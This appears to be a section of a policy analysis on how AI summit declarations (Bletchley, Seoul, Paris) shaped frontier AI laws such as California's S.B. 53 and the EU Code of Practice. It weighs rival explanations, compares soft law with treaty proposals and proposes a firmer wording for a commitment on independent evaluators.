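The shared risk thresholds promised at Seoul are the clearest failure. The French organisers had little interest in catastrophic risk, so vague wording probably wasn't the main reason governments abandoned the thresholds, but it let every government drop the work without having to admit it.

American state legislators dropped the duty to use outside evaluators or auditors unusually easily, removing it from both S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bills' wording was firm, so ambiguity in them can't explain the cuts. The public record also doesn't show opponents citing the Seoul commitments, which made outside evaluation optional.

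Critics of ambiguity have a better example in Europe, where a loose phrase in a binding law gave opponents a legal argument against a firmer rule. The AI Act's preamble treats internal and outside testing as alternatives, so industry objected that the Code's rule on outside evaluation went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS. The final Code kept the rule, with exceptions.

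A vague promise can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, leaving the White House meeting on 29 September, praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal and external reviews, but did not commit to writing a law. Reporters disagreed about what the accord meant for legislation. Rugaber and colleagues thought it could lead to regulation, while Duball concluded that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation.

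It is less clear that the accord stopped any bill. That day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill would have created a federal AI Safety Board with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said Congress must deal with conflicting state laws and not act hastily. Roll Call does not list the accord among his reasons. Early that morning, before the White House meeting, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that negotiations were stuck.

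The accord also didn't end efforts to legislate. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The accord gave at least one powerful politician an alternative to legislation to cite, but no one has yet shown that it changed a vote.

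### Three rival explanations

A term that appears in a declaration and later in a law may not have come from the declaration. The most serious rival explanation is that companies wrote the safety frameworks first, and diplomats and legislators both copied them. The timing fits, since Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. California's findings also fit, since they mention voluntary company frameworks but no summit. This explains the state laws well, including why they let companies choose their own thresholds.

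Company frameworks don't explain everything in the EU Code, which protects outside evaluators' freedom to publish more strongly than any of those frameworks did in 2025. CSIS cites an Oxford study that found considerable agreement between the frameworks and the Code. But companies commented on drafts of the Code, and its drafters knew the frameworks, so we can't tell from the agreement who influenced whom.

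Legislatures might also have acted without the declarations. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and California's S.B. 1047 appeared three months before the Seoul summit, so Seoul can't have prompted either, although the California bill came three months after Bletchley. Ideas would probably have spread without declarations too, through shared drafters such as Bengio and Rishi Bommasani. State legislators coordinated with one another, and some of the campaign groups in Brussels and the American states had the same philanthropic funders. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and doubts that the EU simply exported its rules.

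Europe and California would probably have passed AI laws without the summits, but their contents might have been different. The AI Act's preamble cites "international approaches" as the source of its list of dangers. This is explicit evidence of influence, and the general timing of the laws doesn't refute it.

Capability shocks, the third rival explanation, account for the events of 2026 better than any declaration does. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the White House to consider compulsory review in April, and accidents during testing that summer brought AI safety back to Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, however, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described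 consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. Congress had still passed no law on frontier testing by early December.

Mythos also can't explain S.B. 53 or the EU Code, which both came before it. ChatGPT's release in 2022 may have been the relevant shock for those, but AI advances so quickly that almost any law will follow a striking new model. The shock explanation is more convincing when officials cite a particular event, as they did with Mythos.

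These rival explanations leave only a modest role for the international texts, and an even smaller one for their ambiguity. The international wording that can be traced most clearly into law is the OECD's definition of an AI system and the G7's list of dangers. Both are fairly specific, so drafters can copy them, whereas a phrase like "as appropriate" contains no test to copy. This pattern may partly reflect the method of comparing texts, because distinctive wording is easier to trace than a general expectation that companies should test their models. If a declaration mainly made officials more willing to regulate, the comparison would miss that effect.

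### Soft law, summit pageantry or a treaty?

Wallach and colleagues offer the most practical defence of soft law as a first step. Their proposed system for governing AI has five parts, and they think only one, a body with limited enforcement powers, would need a treaty. Governments could meanwhile start a technical body, certification tools, supporting technology and an observatory to study AI's effects. A later treaty could use what already works. But nothing obliges governments to agree to that treaty. The institutes' network, for example, still can't order a developer to submit a model for testing.

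Under a framework convention, governments would first accept binding but loosely defined obligations, then specify them in protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine this option for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. It partly answers the objection to soft law, because the parties would already have a legal process for adding detail. But governments could still stop after signing the convention, and the Council of Europe's AI convention hasn't yet gained enough ratifications to take effect.

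Raluca Csernatoni of the think tank Carnegie Europe is more critical of the summits. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) calls them "pageantry" that often produces symbolic declarations while hiding the need for enforceable rules. Without enforcement, companies can choose which guidelines to follow. Several leading developers later weakened their promises to pause, which supports that argument. Csernatoni also expected the 2025 Paris summit to push safety aside, and its organisers did drop the thresholds. Stanciuc reports a similar complaint from the French group CeSIA about the 2026 declaration.

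The best argument for voluntary commitments is that the Seoul commitments persuaded more companies to write safety frameworks, which laws can now hold them to. Csernatoni accepts that voluntary commitments matter in the early stages of regulation, but wants summits to lead to binding agreements. The disagreement with Wallach and colleagues is therefore mostly about how long governments can spend on voluntary work before it becomes an excuse for not making binding rules.

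Other writers want binding international rules now. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from technology executives make legal efforts urgent. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares AI with nuclear technology, which exposed the limits of national regulation and led governments to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. The post proposes a treaty-based AI organisation that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further and would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their shared argument is strong because a national law may do little to protect people from a dangerous model built in a country without such a law.

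The forum post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that unclear technical terms needn't prevent negotiations, though critics often object that nobody knows what such a treaty should say. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, shows how negotiators could leave a condition open while agreeing who will set it later. Finke considers a fixed-period limit on the computing power that developers may use to train a model. A new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke also points out that conditions which are easy to verify often measure safety less accurately, so a precise rule can still be a poor measure of safety.

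Enforcement is a harder problem for treaty supporters than definitions. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that even governments negotiating in good faith after a crisis would face intrusive monitoring and struggle to maintain enforcement. Finke's example assumes that China and every NATO member sign, and that breaking the agreement would mainly damage a country's reputation. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so such an agreement looks unlikely soon.

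### Redrafting one sentence

Drafters of the next declaration could avoid some of these problems without settling the threshold. They could name someone to interpret the open terms, set a deadline, and say exactly what a developer must do. The Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds shows that a deadline isn't enough when nobody is responsible for meeting it.

The sentence on evaluators in the November 2026 Paris Declaration would be a good place to start. In the Government of the Netherlands copy, developers commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The verb "support" is also weak, because a company could arguably support evaluation without letting anyone test a particular model. An amended version might read:

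> Before releasing a frontier model, developers will have at least one qualified independent evaluator test it, in proportion to the risk, and will publish the evaluator's name and level of access. By 30 June 2027, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science will publish guidance on which models this covers and who counts as qualified and independent. Until then, each developer will decide these points and publish its reasons.

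This would still not be legally binding. It would also leave the meaning of "frontier" open and allow shorter tests for low-risk models. But anyone could check whether a company had named an evaluator before a release and whether the network had published its guidance on time.

The network would be a better interpreter than national authorities alone, because the United States didn't sign the declaration and no American authority has agreed to interpret it for Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI. The declaration already recognises the network's role in making evaluation methods comparable, so interpreting the declaration would be a modest extension of that role, though the network's members would have to accept it. If they refused, the signatories could give the job to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose government signed.

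The extra burden would probably be small for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators. It would be larger for a signatory such as Mistral, which still had no published safety framework in mid-2026. Some companies may have signed only because a clause protected their existing practices. If they insisted on keeping it, the drafters could ask each company to publish its existing practices.
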